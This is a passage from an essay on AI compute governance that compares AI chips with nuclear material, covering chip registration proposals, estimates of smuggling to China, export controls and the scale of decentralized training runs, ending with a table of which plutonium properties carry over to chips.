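At Stanford in May 2026, Huang said that a billion people have Nvidia GPUs and that he recommends them to his family, but that he doesn't "advocate atomic bombs to anybody" (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*).

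The billion people Huang mentions mostly own graphics cards for games and other ordinary uses. The five largest designers had shipped only about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, or one for every 50 of those people. A proposal to track H100s would affect almost none of them. Huang is also responding to Amodei's remark about North Korea, not the more modest comparison with uranium, though he told Dwarkesh Patel that the uranium comparison was "a lousy analogy" too.

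thedavidsj has a better version of the objection. Large amounts of uranium have two main uses, bombs and electricity. Electricity is useful for almost everything, but the uranium itself isn't. Inspectors can therefore watch a few power stations and ignore everyone who plugs in a kettle. AI chips, by contrast, are themselves the general-purpose technology. To find out whether somebody is using them dangerously, inspectors would have to look at what the users are doing.

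The nuclear industry also has a fairly clear line between peaceful and military work. Klyman and Piliero point out that a country can run power stations on imported fuel without enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, and many countries have promised the United States that they will do neither. AI has no such line, because the same model could help one person develop a medicine and another make a nerve agent.

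In his 2024 briefing paper *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, Eoin McNamara of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs notes that governments develop and guard nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI and profit may conflict with safety. In 2023 companies built 51 notable AI models and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero. McNamara still thinks that governments could track the chips used for training, much as they track weapons-grade material.

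The Astral Codex Ten post answers that governments could regulate a few organisations and leave everyone else alone. Under Plan A, chip factories, large buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections. The post compares this with American rules on medicines such as Xanax, which tightly control factories and pharmacies without turning the country into a police state. An H100 costs about $40,000, so people can be fairly sure their laptops don't contain one. The post also cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers.

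Some of this regulation already exists. According to the same post, US rules from January 2026 on selling certain chips to China require sellers to check their customers much as banks do, and to have an outside lab test the chips' performance.

This is a good answer to the fear that everyone would need a licence for a computer, but it only partly answers thedavidsj, who worries more about privacy inside data centres and the power of whoever is in charge. The post's author spent months looking for a technical way to detect only the very dangerous uses without invading other users' privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

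Under Plan A, data centres that train AI would have to prove that they are running the code they claim to run. Either government could also stop the chips, although according to the Astral Codex Ten post, the technology for doing this securely may not be ready in time. The plan tries to prevent a monopoly by making developers publish their methods and giving other countries a share of compute. The post expresses doubt about this part, because a government could adopt the restrictions without the sharing.

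The objection about ordinary use matters more when the limit is low. A rule for sites with 100,000 chips affects a few dozen companies, which governments already regulate in other ways. A limit of 16 H100s covers equipment worth about $640,000, which many hospitals, universities and medium-sized companies could own for ordinary reasons. Falling compute requirements make this objection much stronger. The compute needed for a given ability falls each year, so a treaty that tries to keep that ability out of reach will have to keep lowering its limit and monitor more and more of these organisations.

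### Can anyone withhold the chips?

AI chips are harder to detect than plutonium because they don't give off radiation that instruments can pick up, and a crate of them looks like a crate of other electronics. Epoch AI follows the largest data centres through satellite images and building permits, but these are little help against smuggling because chips spread across many small data centres don't stand out.

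Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 across the cases in indictments and news investigations. Almost 90% of these come from two cases, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other involving Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. In December 2026, US prosecutors accused a Chinese executive working on behalf of Megaspeed of conspiring to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Courts have not yet tested most of these allegations.

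The true total is probably higher, since investigators don't find everything. Epoch AI assumes that they find about a quarter of smuggling, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. This uncertainty is the main reason its median of 660,000 has such a wide 90% range, from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records also suggest a higher total. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI finds this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

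Suppose inspectors defined a "significant quantity" of chips as enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run in nine months, or 11,000 H100s. Smugglers would then have obtained 60 significant quantities. An agency that lost 60 bombs' worth of plutonium would have failed completely. But the smuggled chips are only about 3% of the world's AI compute, and they are probably spread among many owners. For a government that wants China to have less compute than the United States, the smuggling is a serious flaw in a policy that otherwise works.

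Governments can also choose to undo controls. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the January 2026 rule could allow exports of up to a million chips to China. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so legal sales could have exceeded Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025. Actual sales fell far short because Beijing held chips back and Nvidia later stopped shipping them. The US government takes 25% of the revenue from these sales, according to NDTV. No government treats plutonium this way, though this difference comes from politics rather than from the chips themselves.

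Huang's main argument to Dwarkesh Patel was that controls are pointless because "it's a chip that they can make themselves". He said China could make up for slower chips by using more of them, since it has plenty of energy. China could do this at one large site, but Huawei makes far too few chips to do it everywhere. Patel pointed out that Chinese founders say they are short of compute. Huang replied that they want Nvidia's chips because they are better and easier to program, which suggests that withholding them has some effect.

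Chips and plutonium are alike in that a country can make its own. North Korea made its own plutonium, and China had nuclear weapons before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed. Controls on nuclear material have never kept a determined great power from getting the bomb. They have worked better on smaller countries, which depend on imports and have more to lose from sanctions. If chips are similar, controls should slow China down and work much better against a small country or a terrorist group.

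Horowitz and Kahn's stronger argument is about the long run. They call the nuclear system an export cartel, which works only while its members control something others can't get elsewhere. They think today's chip monopolies are temporary and that controls give China more reason to replace its suppliers. Nobody can rule out that China will succeed, but on the production forecasts described earlier, it won't do so before 2028.

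### Training spread over many sites

Large companies already link their own data centres with fast fibre, and governments can find sites of that size. Training over the ordinary internet, in which many owners each contribute a few chips, is harder to regulate.

Developers have made progress with this. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such run as of its publication in March. Participants trained separate copies of a model with 72 billion weights and pooled what they had learned only once every 30 steps, in a form compressed more than 146-fold. The model trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B.

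That is impressive engineering, but Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Grok 4's training took about a thousand times as much compute. The participants also weren't hobbyists, since each needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Those eight are equivalent to about 20 H100s, which exceeds Scher and colleagues' limit of 16. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* says renting eight B200s costs around $50 an hour. It comes from a competing project, which has since announced a distributed run with a model of 100 billion weights.

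*Agora* (2026), from the company Pluralis Research, comes closer to the idea of volunteers pooling home computers. It reports a run with 330 contributors, most of them using consumer graphics cards. In 40 days they trained a model with 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, at 63% of the efficiency of H100s in a data centre. The run took 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. At the same pace, the group would need over four years to reach 10^24 FLOP and more than 400 years to reach 10^26.

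Bigger networks are possible. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the compute used in the largest training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both rates continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen, mainly because somebody would have to supply the chips.

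It uses two earlier projects as a guide. Folding@home, which used volunteers' computers for protein research, could at its peak have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. Bitcoin's mining equipment cost about $30 billion, and a data centre at that price could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Volunteers alone are therefore unlikely to reach the frontier, but a network that paid its participants as well as Bitcoin does might.

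Distributed training doesn't threaten rules for the very largest runs this decade, but it does limit how low a rule's threshold can be. As Epoch AI notes, regulation that relies on finding large data centres can't cover runs small enough for a scattered network. If 20-fold growth continued from Covenant-72B's total, distributed runs would pass the EU's threshold in spring 2027 and California's around the end of that year. A treaty limit of 10^24 FLOP would become hard to enforce sooner.

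The table sets out which properties of plutonium carry over to chips, and which policies depend on them:

| Property of plutonium | Does it carry over to AI chips? | Policy that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can make the product without it | Yes for training a frontier model, no for copying one | Licences for large training runs |
| Few producers | Yes, more than for plutonium, at least until 2028 | Registering chips at the factory; export controls |
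| A minimum quantity | No, unless superintelligence creates one | A fixed compute threshold as a test of danger |
| The owner can lose it, and inspectors can seize it | Yes for chips, no for weights | Undoing the spread of a dangerous model |
| The amount needed hardly changes | No, it falls every year | Permanently denying an ability to others |
| Inspectors can separate peaceful from military use | Only roughly, by the size of the site or training run | Limits on what owners may do with their chips |
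| Mostly under government control | No, companies own most chips | State custody of the material |
| Inspectors can detect it | Large data centres yes, loose chips no | Finding secret projects; stopping smugglers |
| Suppliers can withhold it | Mostly from small countries, partly and for a time from China | Slowing a rival down; keeping large clusters from terrorists |
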